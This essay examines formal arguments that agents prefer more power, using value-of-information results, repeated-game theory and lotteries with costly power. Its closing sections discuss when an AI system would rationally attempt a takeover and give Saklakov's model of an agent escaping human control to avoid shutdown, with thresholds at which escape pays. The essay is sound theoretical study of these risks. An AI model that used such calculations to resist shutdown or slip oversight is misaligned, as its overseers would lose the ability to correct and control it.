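Ahmed and Salow argue against the assumption that an observation answers a definite question. Their example is an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring directions, such as 52, 53 and 54 when it points to 53. Two of these are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is actually odd. The same error occurs at every position. If the viewer can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that pays $1 if it wins, neither bet is worth buying before looking, but the glance always leads the viewer to buy the losing one.

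An obvious objection is that a viewer who knows the set-up could work out the hand's position, since only a hand at 53 leaves exactly 52 to 54 open. Ahmed and Salow answer that people who glance at a clock can't tell precisely which positions they have ruled out. The example also requires the glance to be quite imprecise. If the viewer ends up at least 50% confident in the true position, looking does no harm, whatever the price of the bets.

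Their other case concerns people who care about risk in ways that violate expected-utility theory. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90, and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. But if tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the gamble. Now suppose they can first learn whether their ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so they may switch options in at least one of them. Because they foresee this, they would rather not have the information.

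Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that still holds in both of their cases: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Someone who could program a machine to bet "odd" exactly when the hand points to an odd number should do so, even though glancing at the clock would be a mistake. The principle relies only on the fact that adding options to a list never makes its best option worse, which is also the starting point of Tarsney's proof about inclusion.

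Bradley and Steele drop the assumption that the agent has precise probabilities. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before learning which urn the coin picked, the agent gives black a probability of one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn it was, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest possible expected value will then decline the bet and get 0. It would therefore pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin picked.

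Wheeler has a similar case in which the agent would rather not learn how a fair coin landed. Bradley and Steele reply by blaming the rule that considers only the worst case. Under a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another beats it on every probability the agent has not ruled out, an agent may sometimes refuse free evidence, but they prove that it never has to.

Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may refuse free information if it doubts its own future reasoning. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A correct guess wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she should decline. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy if she sees the first toss, and then bet on the opposite result. Seeing the toss can't help her and lowers her expected payoff by ε/2,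 so she will choose not to see it if ε is at all above zero.

In Neth's other example the coin has an unknown bias, so seeing the first toss is useful. If Ann responds to it correctly, she gains 1/3 on average. If she becomes overconfident, she takes a much riskier bet and loses 2 on average. When the probability of overconfidence is ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is positive as long as ε is below 1/7. Information that is worth having by some margin therefore stays worth having under a little self-doubt, just as it does with a small fee. Neth thinks that self-doubt explains some everyday refusals of free information, such as a teacher's decision to mark essays without seeing the students' names.

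Defenders of expected-utility theory have often used such failures against its rivals. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined many of them in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), including some that arise when an agent's probabilities add up correctly only over finitely many possibilities. In a passage Neth quotes, they write that Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved set of probabilities is the only theory they know of that never recommends or permits paying to avoid free data. Neth's examples weaken this argument, because Ann has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility but still refuses the information.

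Another defence is that if an agent would be right to pay to avoid some information, that information must have a hidden cost. Bradley and Steele observe that if this is true by definition, the claim that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence becomes empty. Gallow made much the same complaint about cost-free power.

### When a tiny cost changes everything

A single agent that pays c for useless information loses c. In a market, a small cost can do far more damage, because other people adjust to it.

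Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that share prices can't fully reflect information that traders have to pay for. Suppose traders can buy a report on a company, and its contents are worth more than it costs. If the share price reflects everything in the report, anyone can infer the contents from the price, so nobody has a reason to buy it. But if nobody buys it, the price can't reflect it, and a trader who did buy it would make a profit. Neither situation is stable, however little the report costs. If the report were free, the price could reflect all of it.

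In their fuller model, random changes in the supply of shares prevent the price from revealing everything informed traders know. An equilibrium then exists in which those traders keep enough of an advantage to recover the cost of the report. The cheaper the report, the smaller the advantage they need, so the price can reveal more. The claim that prices reflect all information is never exactly true if the report costs anything, but it can be nearly true when the cost is low.

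Peter Diamond's *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971) shows, by contrast, that a small search cost can have a large effect. In a simple version, many shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £4, and every buyer would pay up to £10. If buyers can compare all the prices for free, the shops undercut one another until the price is £4. The result changes if buyers have only a rough idea of the going prices and must visit a shop to see what it charges, with the first visit free and each further one costing 10p. Whatever the shops are charging, the cheapest of them can add 5p, because a customer who has already come in would spend 10p on another visit to save at most 5p. The same reasoning applies at each new price until it reaches £10. A search cost of 10p therefore makes each buyer £6 worse off, and a search cost of a penny would have the same effect.

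This jump depends on the idealisation that every buyer in Diamond's model finds searching costly. Dale Stahl showed in 1989 that if some shoppers can compare prices for free, prices move gradually from the monopoly level to the competitive one as the share of such shoppers rises.

### When rivals know what you know

Information can also hurt its owner directly. Wheeler retells a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which this happens. The game can be pictured as an investor entrusting either a large or a small stake to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds or hide them in one of two banks. One bank is about to fail, and it is equally likely to be either. Each cell gives the investor's payoff first and the partner's second.

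| | Partner shares | Partner uses the sound bank | Partner uses the failing bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stake | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Small stake | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 |

If the partner doesn't know which bank will fail, hiding the money is worth 1.5 on average with a large stake and 0.3 with a small one. Sharing is better in both cases. The partner's choice is therefore predictable, so the investor entrusts the large stake and each of them gets 2.

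Suppose instead that the partner knows which bank is sound, and the investor knows that the partner knows. The partner now does better by hiding the money than by sharing it, whatever the stake. The investor foresees this and entrusts only the small stake, so the partner gets 0.6 instead of 2. The partner would like to promise to ignore the information, but the investor has no reason to believe the promise. If the partner had learned the same fact in secret, the investor would still have entrusted the large stake, and the partner would have got 3.

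Jack Hirshleifer described a social version in 1971, in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*. For example, two farmers know that one of their crops will fail, with equal chances for each. The good crop will be worth 100 and the failed one nothing. If they agree to split the harvest, each is sure of 50. But if a free and accurate forecast reveals whose crop will fail before they agree, the lucky farmer will refuse to split. If each farmer's utility is the square root of what he receives, splitting the harvest gives each a utility of about 7.1. Facing the forecast without an agreement gives each an expected utility of only 5, so both would vote to suppress the forecast before it comes out.

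### What the analogy lends to models of power

Tarsney is right to call Good's theorem informative, but much of its usefulness comes from the accompanying measure of how much an observation is worth. Pettigrew thinks this measure is the real value of the framework, because anyone who has the number can subtract a cost from it, or compare it with the value of another observation or an unrelated activity. People deciding whether to buy a signal know their own payoffs, so they can calculate the number. Someone predicting an agent with unknown goals can't do the same for power, because the gain from a larger set of lotteries depends on those goals.

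The analogy also gives less independent support than it seems to, because free information is a case of inclusion, and the "never worse" half of Good's theorem is the first step of Proposition 1 applied to that case. The travellers who gain nothing from the flexible ticket are therefore in the same position as the bettor with the 60% signal, and those choosing between the two booking offices have a margin, like the bettor with the 80% signal.

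When the expected gain from information exceeds its cost, Good's theorem is a fair precedent for a single agent that trusts its own future choices, but a poor one for an agent among rivals. The kettle buyers lost sixty times their search cost, and the partner was worse off after learning something true for free. Similarly, an agent may be worse off with more options if its neighbours can see them.

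## Do results about endless games describe games that end?

Tarsney's other precedent is the infinitely repeated game, in which the same players meet again and again with no last round. Nobody has ever played such a game, but economists use the theory to explain why rival firms keep prices high without a formal agreement, or why neighbours return favours. Whether this is justified depends on how the results change when the game has an end.

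### How repetition supports cooperation

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true of B. If they play once, both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

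Now suppose that they play for ever and can see each other's past moves. Each has a discount factor δ, the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Suppose also that B plays a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever.

1. If A always cooperates, A gets 3/(1 − δ).
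2. If A defects now, A gets 5 in this round. B defects from then on, so the best A can do is defect as well and get 1 in every later round. The total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Multiply both totals by 1 − δ. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ is at least 0.5.

The calculation is the same in every later round, because the game still ahead is always the same endless game. Two players who both use grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 2), the one-off gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round.

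The folk theorem extends this result to other games and other payoffs. It covers any average payoffs that the players could get from some pattern of moves, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. If δ is close enough to 1, the endless game has an equilibrium with those payoffs.

In the dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so any attainable average above 1 for each player qualifies. That includes 3 each, but also some very unfair arrangements. For example, in every five rounds, both players might cooperate in two, and B might cooperate while A defects in the other three. A then averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2, which B accepts because the alternative is 1. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium too. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes the economist Jean Tirole,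 who called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches". The folk theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes patient players will reach.

### What a known last round does

If A and B both know they will play exactly 100 rounds, they can work out what to do by backward induction, starting from the last round. In round 100 there is no future to protect, so both defect. In round 99 both know they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. Each player ends up with 100 points instead of 300.

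In equilibrium, the players average 1 point a round in every finite game, even if it lasts a million rounds and they are perfectly patient. In the endless game, they can also average 3 in equilibrium. The endless game is therefore not the limit of ever longer finite games, just as Norton's infinite cylinder is a poor guide to long ellipsoids.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites a 1985 result by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna that even a fixed number of rounds can make cooperation possible when the single game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose that A and B play the dilemma twice and can also sue each other, and that a lawsuit leaves both with −2 for the round, whoever starts it. If each expects the other to sue, neither gains by holding back, so suing is a second equilibrium of the single game. The players can therefore plan to sue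 in round two if either defected in round one, and to defect otherwise. Under this plan, cooperating in round one brings a total of 3 + 1 = 4 and defecting brings 5 − 2 = 3, so both cooperate in round one even though they know that round two is the last.

### When δ is the chance of another round

The discount factor δ can represent either a player's impatience or the probability that there will be another round. If a game continues with probability δ after each round, the players reach the third round with probability δ², so a payoff of 3 in that round is worth 3δ² in advance. It is worth the same to an impatient player in an endless game. The two games are strategically equivalent as Kovarik and colleagues define the term, because every combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both.

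A game with a random ending is certain to end eventually. When δ is 0.5, it lasts two rounds on average. A and B can therefore sustain cooperation in a game they expect to last two rounds, but not in one they know will last a hundred. The folk theorem requires only that the players never know that a round is the last, which is often true of firms and neighbours.

Kovarik and colleagues show that the players need not meet more than once. In their setting, two AI agents play the dilemma once. Before they act, a device shows them a simulation of themselves in the same situation. The simulated agents first see a simulation of themselves, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run a further simulation, so the chain eventually stops. The agents at the bottom choose without having seen a simulation, the agents one level up see that choice before making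 their own, and the real agents choose last. Only the real agents' choice affects the payoffs.

If the agents can't tell whether they are real, each must allow for the possibility that its counterparts one level up are watching and will respond to what it does. Let p be the chance that the device runs a simulation at each level. The probability that exactly k simulations run before the real agents choose is pᵏ(1 − p). In an endless game with discount factor p, the round that follows k earlier ones has the same share of the total weight. The one-off game is therefore strategically equivalent to the endless one. Cooperation is possible in the dilemma above when p is at least 0.5, but the one-off game also has the endless game's unfair equilibria.

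A single simulation with no others inside it would not help, because agents who had just watched one would know they were real. For the same reason, the result fails if a capable agent can find out by some test whether it is in a simulation, an objection that Kovarik and colleagues discuss. A fixed limit on the number of nested simulations is also a problem, because agents who have seen the maximum number know that nobody is watching them, and backward induction can start with them.

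A random ending has the same weakness if the players are sure that the game can't go beyond some point. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.75 but play must stop after round 50. Fewer than one game in a million would get that far, yet backward induction from round 50 rules out cooperation in every game. Reinhard Selten and colleagues raised a similar objection to laboratory experiments in 1997, since no experiment can go on for ever. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that the objection holds only if participants are certain at some particular moment that another round is impossible, and that people still playing at that moment would have no reason to be certain. But a theory that rules out cooperation because of a round that is almost never reached probably assumes that players reason more exactly than they do.

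### Players who overlook small gains

Roy Radner relaxed this exactness in a 1980 paper on oligopolies that last for a long but finite time. In an exact equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy, while Radner's near-equilibrium allows gains of up to a small amount ε.

Suppose that A and B both use grim trigger in a game of 100 rounds. The most profitable deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This raises a player's total from 300 to 302, which is 0.02 a round. If the players overlook gains of that size, they can cooperate in all 100 rounds. In a game of N rounds the gain is 2/N a round. So if players overlook gains of up to ε a round, for any ε above zero, a long enough game has a fully cooperative near-equilibrium. The endless game is then a fair guide to long finite games, and it becomes more accurate as 2/N shrinks.

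However, a player who reaches the last round compares 5 with 3 rather than 302 with 300. A stricter version requires the average gain per remaining round from changing plans to be at most ε at every point in the game. If ε is 0.1, both players can plan to cooperate until 19 rounds are left and then defect. The best reply to this plan is to defect one round earlier, which gains 2 points over the 20 remaining rounds. That is 0.1 a round, small enough for the players to ignore. They lose 19 rounds of cooperation whether the game has 100 rounds or 1,000.

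Players in a near-equilibrium can cooperate, but they don't have to. Defecting in every round is an exact equilibrium, and therefore also a near-equilibrium.

### Players who are unsure of each other

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson kept the assumption that players optimise exactly, but made them unsure about each other. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B is committed to grim trigger, and that B will otherwise defect in every round. A can defect throughout, or cooperate until either B defects or the last round arrives, and then defect.

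- If B is a defector, cooperating in round one costs A 1 point.
- If B is committed to grim trigger, cooperating until the last round gains A 2(N − 1) points.

Cooperating is the better plan when p is greater than 1/(2N − 1), which is about 5% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 100. With more doubt than that, it can't be an equilibrium for all uncommitted players to defect from the start. In the model of Kreps and his colleagues, the payoffs and the size of the doubt limit the number of rounds in which anyone defects, however long the game is. These results hold even if nobody is committed to retaliation, as long as the players can't rule it out.

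### The horizon that players perceive

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), Ariel Rubinstein argued that a game should represent how the players see their situation rather than its physical facts. If they always think about the next round and never about the last, the endless game is the right model, even though they will all die one day. The finite game is the right model when the last round affects their plans, however distant it is.

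On this view, an endless game may be the better model even of a short interaction. Rubinstein's textbook with Martin Osborne, *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), gives the example of students told to play the prisoner's dilemma 20 times. Rubinstein and Osborne expected the students to ignore the last round until they were very close to it, and so to reason much as they would in an endless game. Whether a finite or an endless game is the better model is then an empirical question, which experimenters have since studied in some detail.

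### What people do in experiments

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length, matched so that both had the same expected number of rounds. The participants were 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played for money and never met the same partner in more than one repeated game. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. A 3/4 chance of another round gives four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared those games with games of exactly four rounds. The figures below leave out each group's first three games, when most of the learning happened.

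| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with a 3/4 chance of another round | 46.2% cooperate | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| Fixed, after round 4 | 34.6% cooperate | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |

In round 1 both groups could expect the same number of rounds, so the gap between them must come from the type of ending. In the last round of the fixed games, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. But more than a third cooperated in round 1 of the fixed games, where backward induction predicts that nobody will.

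Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. With the first, grim trigger sustains cooperation only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.54. With the second, the threshold is 0.45. When δ was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds with the first set and 18.8% with the second. The small difference in payoffs, which the theory implied would matter at this δ, had a large effect on behaviour.

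Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By the seventh repeated game, 13.9% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 48.8% did when it was. About half of the players therefore defected immediately even where the theory allowed cooperation, and the rates varied widely with the payoffs.

A stricter condition explains some of this variation. It assumes that a player thinks the other is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect in every round. This makes cooperating riskier, and in the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it raises the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.6. In games that met this condition, 55.9% of players cooperated, compared with 16.1% in games that did not.

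The chance of another round affects cooperation much more once people have had practice. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising that chance from 0.105 to 0.895 would increase cooperation by about 14 percentage points in people's first repeated game and about 61 points in their fifteenth.

When Dal Bó asked people how long a game with a random ending would last, their guesses averaged 1.96 rounds where the right answer was 2, and 3.81 where it was 4. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do, and found that players expected a different course of play in games with random endings than in games with fixed ones. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let people choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't, and people cooperated more when it wasn't. But when Volodymyr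 Lugovskyy and colleagues compared games in which people contribute to a shared fund, contributions were no higher with random endings than with fixed ones.

### Does cooperation unravel with practice?

Players who cooperate early in a fixed-length game may not have worked out the backward induction yet. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel tested this in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) by having students at New York University play up to 30 such games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The games had either four or eight rounds. In the "easy" version, a player who cheated a cooperator got 63 instead of the 51 for cooperating, and the victim got 22. In the "difficult" version, the cheater got 87 and the victim got 5.

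| Game | Cooperation in the first round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it worth more, as in the calculation about doubt above. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs that made cooperation equally risky in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. In both, a player has to be about 41% confident that the partner will use grim trigger before that strategy pays better than constant defection. First-round cooperation in the two games was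 statistically indistinguishable.

In the easy eight-round game, people learned to cooperate at the start and to defect sooner at the end. Among pairs who cooperated in round 1, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier with every ten games. So Osborne and Rubinstein were right that players mostly ignore a last round that is some way off, but they ignore it less as they gain experience. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated 1,000 games. First-round cooperation soon fell below 10% in the other three versions. In the easy eight-round game, it stayed high for a very long time but kept slowly declining.

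Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited people online to play ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The 94 who finished played an average of 375 games each. For about a week the first defection came earlier from day to day, as backward induction predicts, and then its timing levelled off. Thirty-six of the players hardly ever defected first, even though they earned less than the others on every day but the first. Both players cooperated to the end in 15% to 20% of games, which is roughly what random pairing would produce if 40% of people never defected first.

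Mao and colleagues used a learning model to show that a large enough minority of committed cooperators can stop the unravelling for good. If they are right, the doubt in the 1982 model was justified, because such cooperators exist. However, the players in this experiment may have guessed that they would keep meeting the same pool of people, which would have made the whole month resemble one long game.

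### What the analogy lends to models of power

The folk theorem alone would be a poor guide to a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Much of its usefulness comes from later work on the ways a game can fall short of being endless while the theorem's result still holds. That work also produced figures, such as the 2/N that a player gains by defecting at the end, or the doubt of 1/(2N − 1) that makes cooperation worth trying. This precedent supports a model of power only to the extent that someone can do the same kind of work on the model's own false assumptions.

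The folk theorem is also a weaker claim than Tarsney's propositions. It establishes that cooperation can be an equilibrium, which is consistent with the finding that only about half of people cooperate in such cases. Tarsney's propositions concern how likely an agent is to choose the more powerful position, so a similar finding would count against them as forecasts.

Two of the repairs have counterparts for power. Economists turned the false assumption that games never end into one that is true of many real games by reading δ as the chance that play continues. "Power is free" can likewise be read more realistically as "the more powerful option costs no more than the alternative". If the fixed and flexible tickets both cost £50, the buyer is £50 poorer in every outcome, and the flexible ticket still offers everything the fixed one does. Inclusion then holds exactly, although neither ticket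 is free.

Radner's repair helps when the prices differ slightly. Suppose the flexible ticket costs one cent more, and travellers treat any difference of a cent or less as a tie and toss a coin. Those who like Amsterdam or Bangkok best go back to choosing at random, while nearly all of those who like Cardiff best still choose the flexible ticket. The probability that a random agent chooses it therefore returns to about 2/3. But this depends on how travellers settle near-ties, just as the right horizon for a game depends on how the players see it. If travellers take the cheaper ticket instead of tossing a coin, the probability is only about 1/3.

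## Do agents still prefer more power when power has a price?

Gallow objects that power is only trivially worth having when an agent gives up nothing for it, and that the same is true of birthday candles. This objection doesn't apply when the agent must give something up, because no definition can settle what an agent will give up for power. Tarsney replied that agents will take some risk to reach a more powerful position. Every agent with a preference will do so under interiority, but only some will under inclusion.

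This reply leaves open how large a risk agents will take and how many will refuse. Gallow has heard it suggested that costs will matter little to superintelligent agents, because they could acquire resources and technology at far lower cost than people can. But a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. A machine that wants to calculate digits of π may be able to seize a power station in a minute and still prefer to keep calculating.

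### Two choices with a price

The following two examples are not from Tarsney's paper. Both have three outcomes, A, B and C, and the agent's utility for each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The larger position lets the agent choose any outcome, but with probability k the agent loses control and the outcome is selected at random, with equal probabilities.

In the first example, the smaller position offers a sure choice of A or B. If k is zero, a random agent chooses the larger position with probability 2/3, as with the free flexible ticket. If k is above zero, an agent whose favourite is A or B always chooses the smaller position, because it guarantees that favourite, whereas the larger one gives only a 1 − 2k/3 chance of it.

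An agent whose favourite is C accepts unless C is only slightly ahead of its second choice. Let g be the gap in utility between C and the second choice, and h the gap between the second and third choices. The agent accepts when g(3 − 2k) is greater than kh. If utilities are evenly spread, a share (3 − 2k)/(3 − k) of these agents accept, and the probability that a random agent chooses the larger position is a third of this share.

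| Chance k of losing control | Probability of choosing the larger position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 33.2% |
| 10% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 26.7% |

Any downside to gaining power weakens the claim that agents prefer more of it, and the size of the downside makes little difference. A one-in-a-million risk would weaken the claim nearly as much as a one-in-a-hundred risk.

In the second example, the smaller position gives the agent less control. Every outcome keeps at least a 5% chance whatever the agent does, so it can give its favourite at most 90%. The larger position gives the favourite 1 − 2k/3 and each of the other outcomes k/3. When k is 3%, that is 98% for the favourite and 1% for each of the others. Every agent with any preference chooses the larger position as long as k is below 15%, and refuses it when k is above 15%. At exactly 15%, the larger position also gives 90%, 5% and 5%.

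The 15% figure depends on what happens when the agent loses control. Suppose losing control always leads to A. The agents most easily deterred by k are those that like A least and value B and C almost equally, since extra control gains them little. Even these agents accept any k below 5%, so all agents do.

Suppose that losing control leads to a fourth outcome, D, which the smaller position rules out. Then some agents will refuse the larger position however small k is, as long as it is above zero, because they hardly care which of A, B and C they get but dread D. If the utility of D is another independent draw of the same kind, the share of agents who refuse is 50k² for any k up to 5%, which is 0.5% of agents at a risk of 1% and 12.5% at a risk of 5%. Neither inclusion nor interiority ranks the two positions when k is above zero, but at a 1% risk, predicting that every agent will choose the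 larger one is wrong for only one agent in 200.

### How large a price each relation allows

Under interiority, there is always some price that every agent will accept. To show this, we rescale each agent's utilities so that its best outcome is 1 and its worst is 0.

1. Every agent with a preference gains something from the larger position when it is free.
2. The gain changes smoothly from one set of utilities to the next, and the rescaled utilities form a closed and bounded set. There is therefore a smallest gain, m, and it is above zero.
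3. A chance k of any outcome on the list, even the agent's worst, costs the agent at most k.
4. Every agent therefore still chooses the larger position when k is less than m.

In the second example m is 0.05, which is why everyone accepted a 5% risk or less of the fixed outcome A, apart from the limiting case at exactly 5%. The result is a little stronger than Tarsney's, which allows the acceptable risk to differ from agent to agent. But it covers only dangers the agent already faces, because interiority fails if the agent can rule out any outcome from the smaller position. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that is perfectly safe in its current position would accept a path that might destroy it.

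Under inclusion, the answer depends on q, the share of agents who strictly prefer the larger position. If the price leaves every indifferent agent worse off, they all refuse the larger position, and the probability of choosing it falls from (1 + q)/2 to about q when the price is tiny. So a majority for the larger position survives a small price only if q is more than one half. In the first example, q is 1/3. When D is the danger, q is 1, and inclusion does nearly as well as interiority. Indifference makes inclusion fragile, just as any fee at all turned the 60% signal into a loss.

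### Why values change smoothly and choices may not

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, is very unlikely to exist. It may even be impossible, if outcomes are specific enough or if no rational agent can be certain of anything empirical. Tarsney therefore needs small departures from absolute power to have small effects. Tarsney argues that the value of a position to a given agent and the probability that a random agent chooses one position over another are both continuous in the sets of lotteries available. Near-absolute power should then be "nearly as attractive to expected utility maximizers" as absolute power.

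Tarsney is right about value. Two positions are within η of each other if every lottery in either one can be turned into a lottery in the other by moving at most η of probability between outcomes. With utilities between 0 and 1, moving η of probability changes expected utility by at most η. So if the best lottery in one position is worth v, the other position has a lottery worth at least v − η. The same holds in the other direction, so the values of the two positions differ by at most η. In the first example, a 1% chance of losing control moves two-thirds of 1% of the probability, so no agent's valuation of the larger position falls by more than 0.0067.

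The probability of a choice behaves differently, because an agent's choice depends only on which position it values more, not on how much more. If an agent values both equally, any change in the value of one, however small, decides its choice. If a share τ of random agents values both equally, a tiny change in one of the positions can raise or lower the probability of choosing it by as much as τ/2, so the probability is continuous only where τ is zero.

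Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that can incur a one-off cost to escape human control permanently, and calls exact indifference "a knife-edge case". That is fair for this model, because the cost can be any number. Under inclusion, though, indifference may be the most common attitude, and in the first example two in three agents are indifferent.

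The first example is a counterexample to the second half of Tarsney's claim. A free choice among A, B and C is absolute power over those outcomes, and a small k makes that power near-absolute. A random agent chooses absolute power with probability 2/3 but near-absolute power with probability 1/3, however close to absolute it is.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can secure without more power. Suppose an agent ranks 100 possible outcomes with no ties and can already guarantee any one of m of them. Only agents whose favourite is among those m are indifferent to absolute power.

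| Outcomes the agent can already secure | Chooses absolute power | Chooses power just short of absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 20 of 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 50 of 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 80 of 100 | 60% | 20% |

Tarsney's conclusion holds, with a small correction, for an agent with few other prospects. No correction is needed if the agent can't guarantee or rule out any outcome or group of outcomes. In that case absolute power is superior by interiority, and power slightly short of it is still superior. For an agent that can already get most of what it might want, the forecast reverses when power is nearly perfect rather than perfect.

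### When is a gamble on near-absolute power worth taking?

So far the agent has lost control only by bad luck after choosing the larger position. An attempt to gain great power can also fail outright. Let S be the value to the agent of succeeding, F the value of failing, and Q the value of the status quo. An expected-utility maximiser makes the attempt when its chance of success p satisfies pS + (1 − p)F > Q, or

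p > (Q − F) / (S − F)

| Case | S | Q | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to lose | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Content, and failure is ruinous | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 90% |
| Content, and failure is mild | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Near-absolute power on offer | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% |
| A modest gain in power on offer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% |

The last two rows give numbers for a contrast Tarsney draws between two possible futures. In one, an AI system's abilities give it a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks of pursuing it were very large. In the other, many powers coexist, as they do among people now. Even the most powerful can't hope for anything like full control, and pursuing power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as "a quiet, carefree,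 private life". The agent then has less to gain, while the status quo and the consequences of failure may be the same, so it needs a far better chance of success. Tarsney concludes that we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in such a world.

An agent may also object to what it must do to gain power. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name, and she will have lied and stolen. Suppose she values her present life at 0.6, having the money and living abroad at 0.9, and being caught at 0.1. Without scruples, she would need a 62.5% chance of success for the theft to be worthwhile. If lying and stealing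 lower the value of success by 0.2, she needs 83%.

Carlsmith thinks that earlier writing on instrumental convergence, including his own, was often too vague about these other terms. They matter less for an AI system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways, because failure is unlikely and the system can probably find a method it doesn't object to. The condition then reduces to S > Q, so the system needs only to see some advantage in having taken over. If the system isn't in that position, Carlsmith finds it much less clear that a takeover attempt would be rational, even for a superintelligent agent.

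How much an agent will give up for power also depends on how long it expects to enjoy that power. In Saklakov's model, the agent earns a reward r in each period, and people shut it down with probability 1% per period unless it escapes their control. To escape, it must give up C and that period's reward. If its discount factor is 0.99, staying under control is worth about 50r and escaping is worth 99r − C, so it will escape if C is less than nearly 49r. If its discount factor is 0.9, staying is worth about 9.2r and escaping only 9r − C. The agent then stays under control even if C is zero, because it values the reward it would lose by escaping more than safety from shutdown.

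Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, and the more patient agent's large margin depends on this. If failure means immediate shutdown, with no further reward, the agent needs about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt, even when C is zero. It would therefore refuse an attempt with a 50% chance of success, although it would give up 49 periods' reward for one that was certain to succeed.

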